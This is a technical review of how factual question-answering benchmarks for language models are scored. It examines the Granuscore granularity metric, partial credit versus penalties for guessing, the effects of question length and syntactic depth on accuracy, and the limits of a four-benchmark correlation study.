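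1. A program extracts the noun phrases from the text and discards very common words such as "the". From "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego", it keeps "Tony Hawk" and "San Diego".
2. A language model called HiT turns each phrase into a point inside a ball. HiT's developers trained it on WordNet, a database that links English nouns to more general ones, as "dog" to "animal". General concepts lie near the centre of the ball and specific ones lie further out, so the distance from the centre is already a rough measure of granularity.
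3. The program compares this point with 999 anchors, which are the points for a fixed random sample of Wikidata entities. It records how similar and how far away each anchor is.
4. A set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, combines these measurements into a raw score. The team trained the trees on GRANOLA-EQ, after rescaling the levels so that every list runs from 1 to 4. A list of three answers has the levels 1, 2.5 and 4.
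5. The program converts the raw score into a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns. A phrase with a score of 30 is coarser than about 30% of them.

A sentence's score is the average of its phrases' scores. For a longer text, the program averages the lowest 80% of the sentence scores, which limits the influence of unusually vague sentences.

The sentence "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" has a granularity score of 29.3. The score rises to 40.3 if the place is "California" and to 54.8 if it is "the United States". Replacing only "Tony Hawk" with "a skateboarder" in the last version raises the score to 74.5. So when a model repeats the subject of a question in its response, the score reflects the granularity of the subject as well as that of the answer.

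### How well Granuscore works

Ellinger and colleagues tested Granuscore on GRANOLA-EQ answers held out from training. They measured how often a method correctly ordered two answers with different levels of detail, which random ordering would do half the time. Some pairs came from the list of answers to a single question, such as "San Diego" and "California". Others came from different questions, such as "skateboarder" and "California", and are harder to place on a common scale.

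| Method | All pairs | Pairs from the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 83.76% | 89.03% |
| Distance from the centre only | 80.82% | 87.86% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to rate each answer | 76.76% | 81.58% |
| Depth in WordNet | 58.12% | 67.32% |
| Word count | 50.49% | 51.54% |

Word count is almost useless for measuring how fine-grained an answer is because coarser answers are often longer. WordNet gives a depth for only 17.61% of the answers because it lacks most names. HiT avoids this problem because it can place any phrase in the ball.

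Distance from the centre alone does nearly as well as the full method, so most of Granuscore's success comes from HiT rather than from the anchors and trees. The number of anchors hardly matters. With 33 anchors instead of 999, the method still orders 83.37% of all pairs correctly. Ellinger and colleagues chose 999 because it did best on the test data, so the reported accuracy is slightly too high.

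A more serious limitation is that PaLM 2-L wrote the lists used for both training and testing. The 83.76% therefore measures agreement with a language model's ordering, which people checked on only a small sample. The right level can also depend on the question. "England" appears 487 times in the cleaned data, at every level from 1 to 4, but Granuscore gives it the same score each time. The method relies on WordNet both for training HiT and for the final percentiles, so it may be less reliable in specialised fields that WordNet covers poorly.

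The original paper did not compare Granuscore with human judgements of granularity in a dedicated study. Ellinger and Groh later did so, with much weaker results. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers, one from a model before additional training and one from the same model afterwards. They initially agreed on 68% of the pairs and settled the others by discussion. In 162 pairs, they could decide whether one answer was finer-grained or both were equally fine-grained.

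Granuscore matched the annotators' decision on 58.0% of these pairs, and word count matched it on 64.2%. A combination of the two reached 69.8%, and a language model given the annotators' instructions reached 75.3%. Always choosing "equally fine" would have matched 49%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those from GRANOLA-EQ, which excluded ties. The annotators also considered only the information that answered the question, whereas Granuscore averaged every noun phrase in the sentence. Word count probably did better here because the additional training tended to make answers shorter and coarser. Even so, the low agreement is a reason not to rely on Granuscore for comparing two individual answers. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces the effect of random errors, but not of systematic ones.

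### Whether coarser answers deserve credit

The main argument for giving credit for less precise answers is that strict scoring encourages models to invent details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that is unsure of a date can therefore gain more by guessing "September 30" than by answering "Sometime in autumn".

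Suppose a model is 90% sure of the year someone was born but knows nothing about the day. If the gold answer is a full date, replying with only the year scores zero. A random date in that year has a probability of 0.9/365, or about 0.25%, of being correct, so guessing has a higher expected score than the honest answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance that mistakes cost points. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

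*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, for example, a mistake costs three points. This would stop the model from guessing the date, but it would not reward it for knowing the year. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested penalties for errors on SimpleQA. Four leading models answered each question twice and declined if their two responses were inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error was penalized by one point. The other three models also had lower accuracy and higher penalized scores. The models in this experiment declined rather than giving coarser answers, but DRAG involves a similar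 trade-off, with fewer errors and fewer exact correct answers.

The opposing argument is that accepting every true answer rewards vagueness. Ellinger and Groh illustrate this with generic sentences such as "*The Adding Machine* was written by an author", which require no knowledge of the book. They compared such sentences with models' real responses under a rule that prefers a true answer to no answer, no answer to a false one, and the more specific of two true answers. The generic sentences won more often than they lost against each of the four models. Against Qwen3.5-9B they won 80% of the comparisons, mainly because the model's answers were often wrong.

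Partial credit avoids both extremes, but someone has to decide how much a coarser answer is worth. In GRANOLA-EQ, the credit depends on how many levels PaLM 2-L happened to write and on the choice of *λ*. Ellinger and Groh instead base it on how many possibilities an answer rules out:

*G* = log(*Ω*₀/*Ω*) / log(*Ω*₀/*Ω*\*)

Here *Ω*₀ is the number of possibilities before the answer, *Ω* is the number that remain after it, and *Ω*\* is the number that remain after the finest possible answer. For places, *Ω*₀ is 1,092 cities and *Ω*\* is 1. Naming the right country leaves about 32 cities and scores log(1,092/32)/log(1,092), or about 0.5. For dates, the possibilities span 1,000 years, so naming the right year scores 0.54 and naming the right century scores 0.18.

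Even with this scale, which model scores higher can depend on the penalty for errors. Ellinger and Groh trained each model to give the finest answer on which at least 16 of its 20 sampled responses agreed, or to say "I don't know" if there was no such answer. With a penalty of one point per error, the training raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score on dates from 0.20 to 0.38. Without the penalty, the score fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57. On places, the training lowered all four models' scores without the penalty but raised three of them with it.

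Strict scoring suits a claim that a model can supply exact facts, such as a full date for a legal form. Partial credit suits a claim about how much the model knows, as long as generic answers earn almost nothing. For longer texts, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) replaced uncertain statements with less specific ones instead of deleting them. Across five models and two benchmarks, this balanced reliability and retained information better than the alternatives tested.

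Judges differ in how specific an answer must be. SimpleQA's instructions require the whole gold answer, whereas the judge in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) accepts a less specific response if it still answers the question correctly. Two evaluators could therefore report different accuracies for the same responses, and the difference would be largest for a model that often gives less specific answers when its uncertainty is high.

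## Question length, answer length and syntactic depth

Question length tends to vary with other properties of a question. For example, asking for a more exact answer often makes a question longer, as when SimpleQA's trainers had to specify "which city". Studies relating length to accuracy have found conflicting results on whether longer questions are harder or easier, and most of the effects they report are small. There is much less evidence about syntactic depth, which is how deeply the phrases of a sentence are nested inside one another.

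### How to measure length and depth

Researchers measure length in characters, words or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Which text they count matters more than which unit they use, because the same questions are usually long by all three measures. In multiple-choice tests, some researchers include the answer options, so a short question with long options can be counted as long.

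A dependency tree represents a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its head. For example, an adjective depends on its noun, and a subject depends on its verb. Only the root, usually the main verb, has no head. Syntactic depth is the number of links in the longest chain from the root to any other word.

In "Where was Dante born?", the root is "born". The other three words all depend directly on it, so the depth is 1.

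A nested question can have the same answer: "Where was the author of the poem that describes the nine circles of Hell born?" The root is again "born", and the longest chain is

born → author → poem → describes → circles → Hell → of

"Author" is the subject of "born", and "poem" modifies "author". The clause headed by "describes" modifies "poem", "circles" is the object of "describes", and "Hell" modifies "circles". The last "of" depends on "Hell". The chain from "born" to that "of" has six links, so the depth is 6.

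Splitting the nested question into two sentences makes it much shallower:

| Wording | Words | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Dante born? | 4 | 1 |
| Where was the author of the poem that describes the nine circles of Hell born? | 15 | 6 |
| A poem describes the nine circles of Hell. Where was its author born? | 13 | 3 |

The last version is almost as long as the nested one and requires the same knowledge, but it is only half as deep. Its depth is that of its first sentence, which is the deeper of the two.

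Depths are comparable only if they come from the same parser, the program that builds the dependency tree, and are calculated by the same rules. Some parsers make "of" the head of "Hell" instead of the reverse, which gives the nested question a depth of 7. Some researchers count the words in the chain instead of the links, which adds one. For a text with several sentences, they can average the depths instead of taking the largest.

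### Why added words can help or hurt

Adding words to a question can make it answerable. The SQuAD question "What day was the game played on?" cannot be answered without its passage. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had a language model rewrite it to ask for the date of Super Bowl 50 at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara. A model can answer this longer question without the passage.

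Details can also help when the subject is clear without them. Another question in the same study asks which year French naval deployments defended the Fortress of Louisbourg. It includes the details that the fortress is on Cape Breton Island and that the defence secured the approaches to Quebec. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that such details give a model more to match against text from its training. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models have stored many facts that they fail to recall when a question differs from the text they learned from.

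Other additions make a question harder because they require more knowledge. To answer the nested question about Dante, a model has to know who wrote the poem and where he was born. If it recalls each fact with probability 0.8, independently of the other, it will answer correctly 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. For a question that requires *k* such facts, the probability is 0.8 to the power *k*, or about 33% for five facts.

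Irrelevant details may also mislead a model. Medical exam questions often describe a patient at length, but only some of the description matters for the answer. In *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*, Alfertshofer, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) suggest that the extra information gives ChatGPT more ways to reach a wrong answer.

A word count does not distinguish between these additions, so whether longer questions are easier or harder in a study depends on what makes them longer.

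### Longer questions written by language models

Majurski and Matuszek tested whether language models could write benchmarks from documents. They took 100 passages from each of 12 existing question sets, including SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and had 13 models write new questions about them. They compared the new questions with the original human ones, most of which a model had lightly rewritten so that they made sense without the passage. The models taking the test saw only the questions.

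The new questions were usually longer than the human-written ones. Accuracy was higher on the new questions, and the advantage tended to grow with question length. Majurski and Matuszek call this a "rough trend" and give no coefficient. The trend appeared in both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

The most extreme case was GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote very long questions. Every model scored close to 100% on GPT-4.1 mini's multiple-choice set, so the scores hardly distinguished between models. These scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with accuracy on the human questions, compared with 0.74 for scores on a mixture of questions from five other writers.

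The long and short questions also differ in content, so this comparison does not show that adding words to a question makes it easier. Majurski and Matuszek give the example of two questions about antibiotic use in livestock, which different models wrote from the same passage. GPT-4.1 mini's question has 37 tokens and asks how this use speeds up bacterial resistance and what that means for global health. Two of its three wrong options are that access to antibiotics prevents resistance and that their use in livestock has no significant effect. Both contradict the question, so a model could rule them out without knowing any biology.

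Llama 4 Maverick's question has 22 tokens, and each of its options is a possible mechanism, such as a change in human gut bacteria. The longer question looks easier mainly because its wrong options are less plausible. A proper test of length would add details to one question without changing its answer or options.

### Longer medical exam questions

Studies of medical exams have found either the opposite relationship or none. They are only indirect evidence about short factual questions, because the exam questions are all multiple-choice and many require reasoning about a patient as well as knowledge. The studies also tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

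Overlapping groups of researchers carried out three of the studies in 2023, using practice questions for the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* (Knoedler, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) covered Step 1, Alfertshofer and colleagues covered Step 2, and *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* (Knoedler, Alfertshofer and colleagues, 2024) covered Step 3. The table shows the rank correlation between a question's length in characters and a correct answer. A negative value means the model did worse on longer questions.

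| Exam | Model | Questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | ChatGPT 3.5 | 2,377 | −0.010 (not significant) |
| Step 2 | ChatGPT 3.5 | 3,000 | −0.076 |
| Step 3 | ChatGPT 3.5 | 1,840 | −0.069 |
| Step 3 | ChatGPT 4 | 229 | not significant |

Even the largest of these correlations is tiny. On Step 2, the questions that ChatGPT answered correctly averaged 1,304 characters and the others averaged 1,346, a difference of about 3%. Question difficulty for human users of the question bank had a much stronger correlation, at −0.290. In samples of this size, an effect can be statistically significant and still make little difference to a score.

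The researchers could test ChatGPT 4 on only 229 questions, and it answered just 35 incorrectly, so they could easily have missed a small effect of length. The result therefore does not show that newer models are unaffected by length.

On Step 1, longer questions were slightly easier for human users, which might have hidden a negative effect of length on ChatGPT's accuracy. Any hidden effect must have been small, because the correlation between length and accuracy, adjusted for human difficulty using the study's reported correlations, is about −0.04 for characters and −0.02 for words.

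The fourth study used a different exam and more models. Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, tested models on 874 questions from Polish licensing exams. For each model, they estimated how the probability of a correct answer, *P*, changes with length:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*x*)))

Here *x* is the natural logarithm of the number of words in the prompt, including the answer options. If *β*₁ is negative, longer questions are harder. Doubling the length multiplies the odds of a correct answer, *P*/(1 − *P*), by 2 to the power *β*₁.

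The estimates of *β*₁ were negative for all seven main models. Five were statistically significant, ranging from −0.41 to −0.71. The estimate for Llama 3 70B was −0.46, so under the formula, a 75% chance of answering a question correctly would fall to about 68% on a question twice as long. For Phi 3 Medium, which had the largest effect, doubling the length would lower the chance from 68% to 56%.

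The estimates for the two most accurate models, GPT-4o (−0.28) and Claude Opus (−0.20), were not significant. Length may matter less for stronger models, as Bean and colleagues suggest, but GPT-4o made only about 140 mistakes on the Polish questions, too few for a precise estimate.

These regressions include no other property of the questions, so they cannot separate the effect of length from the effects of subject and difficulty. GPT-4o answered 94% of the public health questions correctly but only 74% of those on bioethics and medical law. If questions in the harder subjects were longer, length would appear to lower accuracy even if it had no effect.

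Even if length caused the whole effect, it would be too small to explain the largest differences between benchmarks. Ellinger and colleagues found accuracy of 43% on one benchmark and 5% on another. If Phi 3 Medium's estimate of −0.71 also applied to short factual questions, the questions in the harder benchmark would have to be about 40 times as long for length alone to explain that gap.

*KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) cites two of these medical studies as a reason for generating questions of many different lengths. Varying the length takes little effort, but it does not ensure that length is balanced between topics or difficulty levels unless the benchmark's builders check each group separately.

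### When the type of question explains the difference

Length and word frequency can mislead when a benchmark mixes several tasks, as *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) shows. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 24 models on 1,400 multiple-choice questions about perception, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. They wrote the questions to depend on sensory experience rather than factual knowledge.

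For most models, questions answered incorrectly were typically only one to three words longer than those answered correctly, although the difference was statistically significant. Their words were also more common on average, the opposite of what would be expected if rare words made questions harder.

The task averages show why. The table lists them for six of the nine tasks, along with GPT-4o's accuracy on each. Length is in tokens and includes the answer options. A higher frequency score means more common words.

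| Task | Mean length | Mean word frequency | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or cutting letters and numbers | 23.0 | 5.60 | 44.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 33.5 | 5.50 | 51.3% |
| Positions of the body | 30.2 | 5.70 | 54.0% |
| Colours in nature | 54.6 | 4.76 | 77.5% |
| Touch | 14.0 | 4.85 | 86.0% |
| Smell | 16.8 | 5.07 | 94.5% |

The three hardest tasks require spatial reasoning, and their questions use common words for shapes, numbers and parts of the body. The easier tasks use rarer words, such as the names of particular animals, plants and foods. Common words therefore correlate with wrong answers across the benchmark, even if they don't make any individual question harder. Question length doesn't track task difficulty, since the questions about colours in nature are by far the longest but not the hardest.

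Yang and colleagues conclude that the type of question affects accuracy more than length or word frequency does. They did not hold the task fixed when they compared correct and wrong answers, so their comparison does not show whether longer questions are harder within a single task. A factual benchmark can have the same problem if, for example, its science questions are both longer and harder than its sport questions.

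### Several facts in one query

A query can also be long because it asks for several facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared models' answers to the same questions asked separately and together. The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half with many page views and half with few. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long query that asked for all five facts. The researchers checked all the questions by hand and then tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

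All but the two smallest models were more accurate when asked for each fact separately than when asked for five at once. For a typical model, between 73% and 78% of the facts had the same result both ways, and most of the others were correct in the short answer and wrong in the long one. Because the facts are identical, this is better evidence than a comparison between different questions. It shows that asking for five facts at once lowers accuracy, but not that a long question about a single fact would do the same.

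Within the long queries, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this decline to the growing burden of handling several requests. But o3-mini may have started with the best-known fact about each topic and moved on to more obscure ones. Shuffling the requests, or asking for each fact in a separate query and comparing the accuracy, would distinguish between these explanations.

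They also found that correct answers tended to follow one another. After four correct answers in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. They interpret this as momentum, in which one correct answer makes the next more likely.

Differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 40%, and no answer affects another. If it answers four questions in a row correctly on one topic, that topic is almost always from the first half, so the chance that the fifth answer is correct is about 60%. Such differences are likely in the study because it includes both much-viewed and little-viewed pages.

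### Answer length

When models answer in their own words, the length of the gold answer and the length of the response affect accuracy differently. A longer gold answer often has more parts, and a judge that requires all of them gives no credit if one is missing. But longer gold answers are also often less specific and therefore easier, so their length is a poor guide to how much a model has to know.

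A longer response gives a model more chances both to include the gold answer and to contradict it. Evaluators can limit the effect of length differences between models by setting the same length limit for all of them. Ellinger and colleagues set a limit of five sentences, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues allowed one sentence for each short question.

In multiple-choice tests, the effect of answer length depends on how the evaluator obtains the model's choice. One method shows the model all the options and asks for the letter of the best one. Majurski and Matuszek let models see the options and found that accuracy did not generally rise with option length. The exception was again GPT-4.1 mini's set, which had the longest options and unusually high scores.

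In the other method, the evaluator adds each option to the question in turn and calculates the option's log-likelihood, rather than asking the model to choose. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens, each given the text before it. Each additional token normally makes this sum more negative, which favours short options. To correct for this, evaluators often divide the sum by the number of tokens, but the resulting average can favour long options instead.

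Suppose one option has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and another has six tokens, the first with a probability of 0.1 and the other five with 0.5 each.

| Option | Total log-likelihood | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | −3.69 | −1.23 |
| Six tokens | −5.77 | −0.96 |

The option with the less negative score wins, so the short option wins on the total and the long option wins on the average. Averaging helps the long option because its improbable first token counts for less among six tokens than it would among three.

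Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found that longer endings had higher average log-likelihoods in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning in which a model selects the most plausible of four endings to a short text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it was not. The total log-likelihood and the log-likelihood per byte also varied with length.

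The 13-point difference may not come entirely from length. Humans wrote the correct endings, while a language model from 2018 wrote the wrong ones, and Chizhov and colleagues found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 69% of the items. The wrong endings may have been especially poor in the items where the correct one was longest. The endings themselves clearly have a strong effect on the scores, because about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the researchers removed the question or replaced it with meaningless text.

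This bias affects only tests that score the likelihood of the options, so it cannot explain differences on SimpleQA or other benchmarks where a judge grades a model's own response.

### Syntactic depth

There is little evidence that deeply nested questions lower accuracy in closed-book tests. None of the length studies described here measured syntactic depth. Longer sentences usually have deeper parse trees, so length, or other factors that vary with it, could explain a correlation between depth and accuracy.

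The nearest evidence comes from reading tests, where the model is given the relevant text. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write multiple-choice questions about passages from seven different sources. Neither the length of a passage nor its readability significantly affected question difficulty. Readability formulas typically combine sentence length with word length or familiarity, so they reflect syntax only roughly. The result also concerns the passages rather than the wording of the questions, and the models tested are now old. The finding is a reason not to assume that complicated text produces difficult questions, but it does not show how a model handles a question with nested clauses about a fact it must recall.

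A direct test would pair a nested question with a flat one about the same fact, as in the two longer questions about Dante. Both versions would need the same names, clues and gold answer, and nearly the same number of words. Otherwise, the questions would again differ in how much they reveal or how much knowledge they require.

It would also need a third version that changes the wording but not the depth. Chizhov and colleagues cite earlier work in which small prompt changes significantly altered models' performance on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If accuracy changed as much after this rewording as after a change in depth, the cause would be general sensitivity to wording rather than difficulty with nested sentences.

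## Testing six question properties across four benchmarks

Benchmarks differ in answer granularity, word frequency, length and syntactic depth, and any of these might explain why models score higher on one than on another. Ellinger and colleagues compared these properties on FACTS Parametric, SimpleQA, SQuAD and TruthfulQA. They found that accuracy was higher on benchmarks with coarser gold answers and concluded that the other properties do not fully explain this trend. But word frequency follows accuracy just as closely as granularity does, and four benchmarks are too few to separate their effects.

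### The experiment

The study used 16,689 items: 1,047 from FACTS Parametric, 4,255 from SimpleQA, 10,570 from SQuAD and 817 from TruthfulQA. Five open-weight models answered them: Qwen3 in three sizes (0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters), OLMo 3 7B and DeepSeek V3.2. The study ran Qwen3 8B twice, with and without reasoning, giving six model settings. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was the judge.

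Mean accuracy across the six settings was 4.99% on FACTS Parametric, 7.80% on SimpleQA, 30.24% on SQuAD and 43.47% on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model, did best. Every model showed the same overall trend, though it was weakest for the smallest one.

Ellinger and colleagues kept only responses that finished within a limit of 512 tokens, or 2,048 with reasoning. If a model produces longer reasoning for hard questions, dropping its unfinished responses removes more hard items than easy ones and raises its measured accuracy.

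### SQuAD without its passages

The models answered SQuAD's questions without the passages. Researchers have used SQuAD this way since at least 2021, when *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* presented this as a new adaptation of the dataset.

Removing the passages greatly lowers scores. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) tested five models on 500 SQuAD questions with and without the passages. They counted a response as correct if it contained a gold answer.

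| Model | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 98% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 31% |

One reason for the drop is that many of the questions are unclear on their own. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) reports that readers could understand 67.4% of 500 hand-labelled SQuAD training questions without any context. Another 22.6%, such as "What individual is the school named after?" from the article on Harvard University, required the article's title. The remaining 10%, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", required the paragraph itself.

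Models also score lower on unclear questions in other datasets. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a classifier to find underspecified questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and two other datasets. When given no passages, every model scored significantly lower on these questions than on fully specified ones in the same dataset.

Models also fail because they cannot recall the fact. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, tested small models on SQuAD questions whose answers appear in the models' public training text. Models with about 2 billion parameters answered 17–23% of these questions correctly without the passage and 74–78% with it.

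The unclear questions may even determine which of the two easier benchmarks, SQuAD or TruthfulQA, has the higher accuracy. Suppose that 67.4% of the SQuAD questions in the Granuscore study were clear and that the models failed all the others. Their accuracy on the clear questions would then be 30.24/0.674, or about 45%, slightly above the 43.47% for TruthfulQA. This is the extreme case, since a model can sometimes guess what an unclear question refers to. If the models had been given the passages, SQuAD would almost certainly have been the easiest of the four benchmarks.

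### Word frequency, depth and length

Ellinger and colleagues measured six properties: the word frequency, dependency tree depth and length of both the questions and the gold answers. The table shows their averages. The last column shows each property's rank correlation with accuracy, calculated from these averages.

| Property | FACTS Parametric | SimpleQA | SQuAD | TruthfulQA | Rank correlation with accuracy |
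|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.0% | 7.8% | 30.2% | 43.5% | |
| Word frequency, question | 0.153 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.808 | 1.0 |
| Word frequency, answer | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.062 | 1.051 | 1.0 |
| Depth, question | 3.518 | 6.315 | 4.939 | 4.775 | 0.2 |
| Depth, answer | 2.265 | 1.859 | 2.249 | 4.244 | 0.4 |
| Length, question | 6.198 | 16.310 | 10.198 | 10.620 | 0.4 |
| Length, answer | 3.108 | 2.240 | 2.957 | 9.118 | 0.4 |

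A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, rank the benchmarks from 1 to 4 by accuracy and again by the property, and let *d* be the difference between a benchmark's two ranks. For *n* benchmarks, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

which for four benchmarks is 1 − Σ*d*²/10. For example, the ranks for question length, from the least to the most accurate benchmark, are 1, 4, 2 and 3. The differences from the accuracy ranks are 0, 2, −1 and −1, and their squares add up to 6, so *ρ* is 0.4.

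Ellinger and colleagues describe the relationship between word frequency and accuracy as "mild" and find no comparably consistent relationship for length or depth. They add that fine-grained concepts tend to be rare, so word frequency partly reflects granularity. They conclude that surface properties of the text do not fully explain the granularity trend.

Both word-frequency rows put the benchmarks in exactly the same order as accuracy, and granularity cannot improve on that match, so the table gives no reason to treat word frequency as the weaker explanation. If fine-grained answers tend to be rare, they may be hard because of their rarity rather than their granularity. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment gives independent evidence that rarity lowers accuracy, although they counted documents rather than words. The four-benchmark study did not measure entity popularity, so granularity's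 apparent effect could also reflect popularity.

Word frequency may be a proxy for question style. Many questions in FACTS Parametric look like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown", an example given by Cheng and colleagues. Such questions are short and omit words like "the" and "was", whereas SimpleQA's questions are longer and more fully specified. A few words of this kind are so much more common than all others that they dominate an average of plain frequencies. A benchmark of full sentences can therefore have a higher average than one of search queries even if its facts are just as obscure. TruthfulQA's gold answers also have more room for common words because they are about three times as long as those in the other benchmarks.

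The averages seem to be of plain frequencies rather than logarithms. Ellinger and colleagues used the program wordfreq, whose main function returns a word's frequency as a number between 0 and 1, according to its PyPI page. The value for TruthfulQA's answers is 1.051, so it must have been rescaled, perhaps to a percentage. Rescaling does not change the order of the benchmarks.

Dates and numbers are also a problem. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, the program estimates the frequency of a multi-digit number from the number of digits, the first digit and whether it looks like a year, instead of counting each number separately. For example, the gold answer to a FACTS Parametric question about the boiling point of triphosgene is 206 °C, but the program's frequency for "206" indicates almost nothing about how often that fact appears in text.

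### What four benchmarks can show

Four benchmarks can be ranked in 24 orders. If a property is unrelated to accuracy, all 24 are equally likely, and two of them match the accuracy ranking perfectly, one in the same order and one in reverse. The probability of a perfect match by chance is therefore 2/24, or 8.3%. Even a perfect match misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, unless the researchers predicted the direction in advance, which halves the probability to 4.2%.

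Testing several properties makes a chance match more likely. With six independent properties, the probability that at least one matches perfectly is

1 − (1 − 2/24)⁶ ≈ 0.41

or about 41%. The six properties here overlap, so this figure is only a guide. Longer answers have deeper trees, for example, and answer length and answer depth rank the benchmarks identically. For the same reason, the two perfect correlations for word frequency do not amount to two separate pieces of evidence.

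The weaker correlations are no more informative. An unrelated property would have a rank correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, in 18 of the 24 possible orders. The correlation of 0.4 for length could therefore occur even if length had no effect, but length may also have a real effect that other differences between the benchmarks offset.

Small differences can also change these correlations considerably. Gold answers have an average depth of 2.265 in FACTS Parametric and 2.249 in SQuAD. Swapping those two values would raise the correlation between answer depth and accuracy from 0.4 to 0.8. Swapping the benchmarks' average answer lengths, 3.108 and 2.957, would have the same effect.

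The accuracy order also depends on the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on FACTS Parametric (63.2%, in Cheng and colleagues' tests) than on SimpleQA Verified (55.3%, in Haas and colleagues' tests), and Haas and colleagues found almost the same performance on the original SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage on FACTS Parametric, because Cheng and colleagues used it to draft the gold answers, with the help of search, and to judge the responses. The open-weight models in the Granuscore study may have had a disadvantage, because Cheng and colleagues had filtered the FACTS Parametric questions against other open-weight models.

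The correlation for word frequency would fall from 1 to 0.8 if FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA swapped places in the accuracy order, or if SQuAD ranked above TruthfulQA.

More models or more items would not solve the problem, because there would still be only four benchmarks. A regression on the four averages also cannot adjust for several properties at once. With a constant and any three properties, it can usually reproduce four accuracy figures exactly, even if the properties have no effect on accuracy. Separating the effects of granularity and word frequency in this way would take many more benchmarks, including some with fine-grained answers made of common words and some with coarse answers made of rare words.

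Ellinger and colleagues also report very small *p*-values alongside the trend, but these test whether the benchmarks differ in granularity. They compared the Granuscores of the gold answers in each pair of benchmarks using the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Every pair differed significantly, with *p* at most 0.0011, and the *p*-values for question granularity were far smaller still. This is good evidence that the benchmarks differ in granularity, but no evidence that granularity affects accuracy, because the test does not use accuracy data.

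### Granularity of correct and wrong responses

Ellinger and colleagues also combined the items from all four benchmarks and compared granularity across individual responses. The table shows the average Granuscore for each outcome. A higher score means coarser text.

| Text | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Gold answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
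| Model's response | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

The largest difference is in the gold answers, which averaged 59.4 when the model was correct and 45.8 when it was wrong. The averages for the questions differed by less than 5 points. This matters for one use that Ellinger and colleagues suggest, helping to decide when a system should rely on its own knowledge and when it should use a tool, because the system has the question at that point but not the gold answer.

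They then calculated a granularity gap for each item by subtracting the gold answer's score from the response's score. Based on the averages in the table, the gap is 10.2 points for correct responses, 20.2 for wrong ones and 23.8 for those not attempted. The gap is larger for wrong responses than for correct ones only because their gold answers were finer, by 13.6 points. The wrong responses were themselves 3.6 points finer than the correct ones, so the larger gap does not show that models fail by giving answers that are too coarse.

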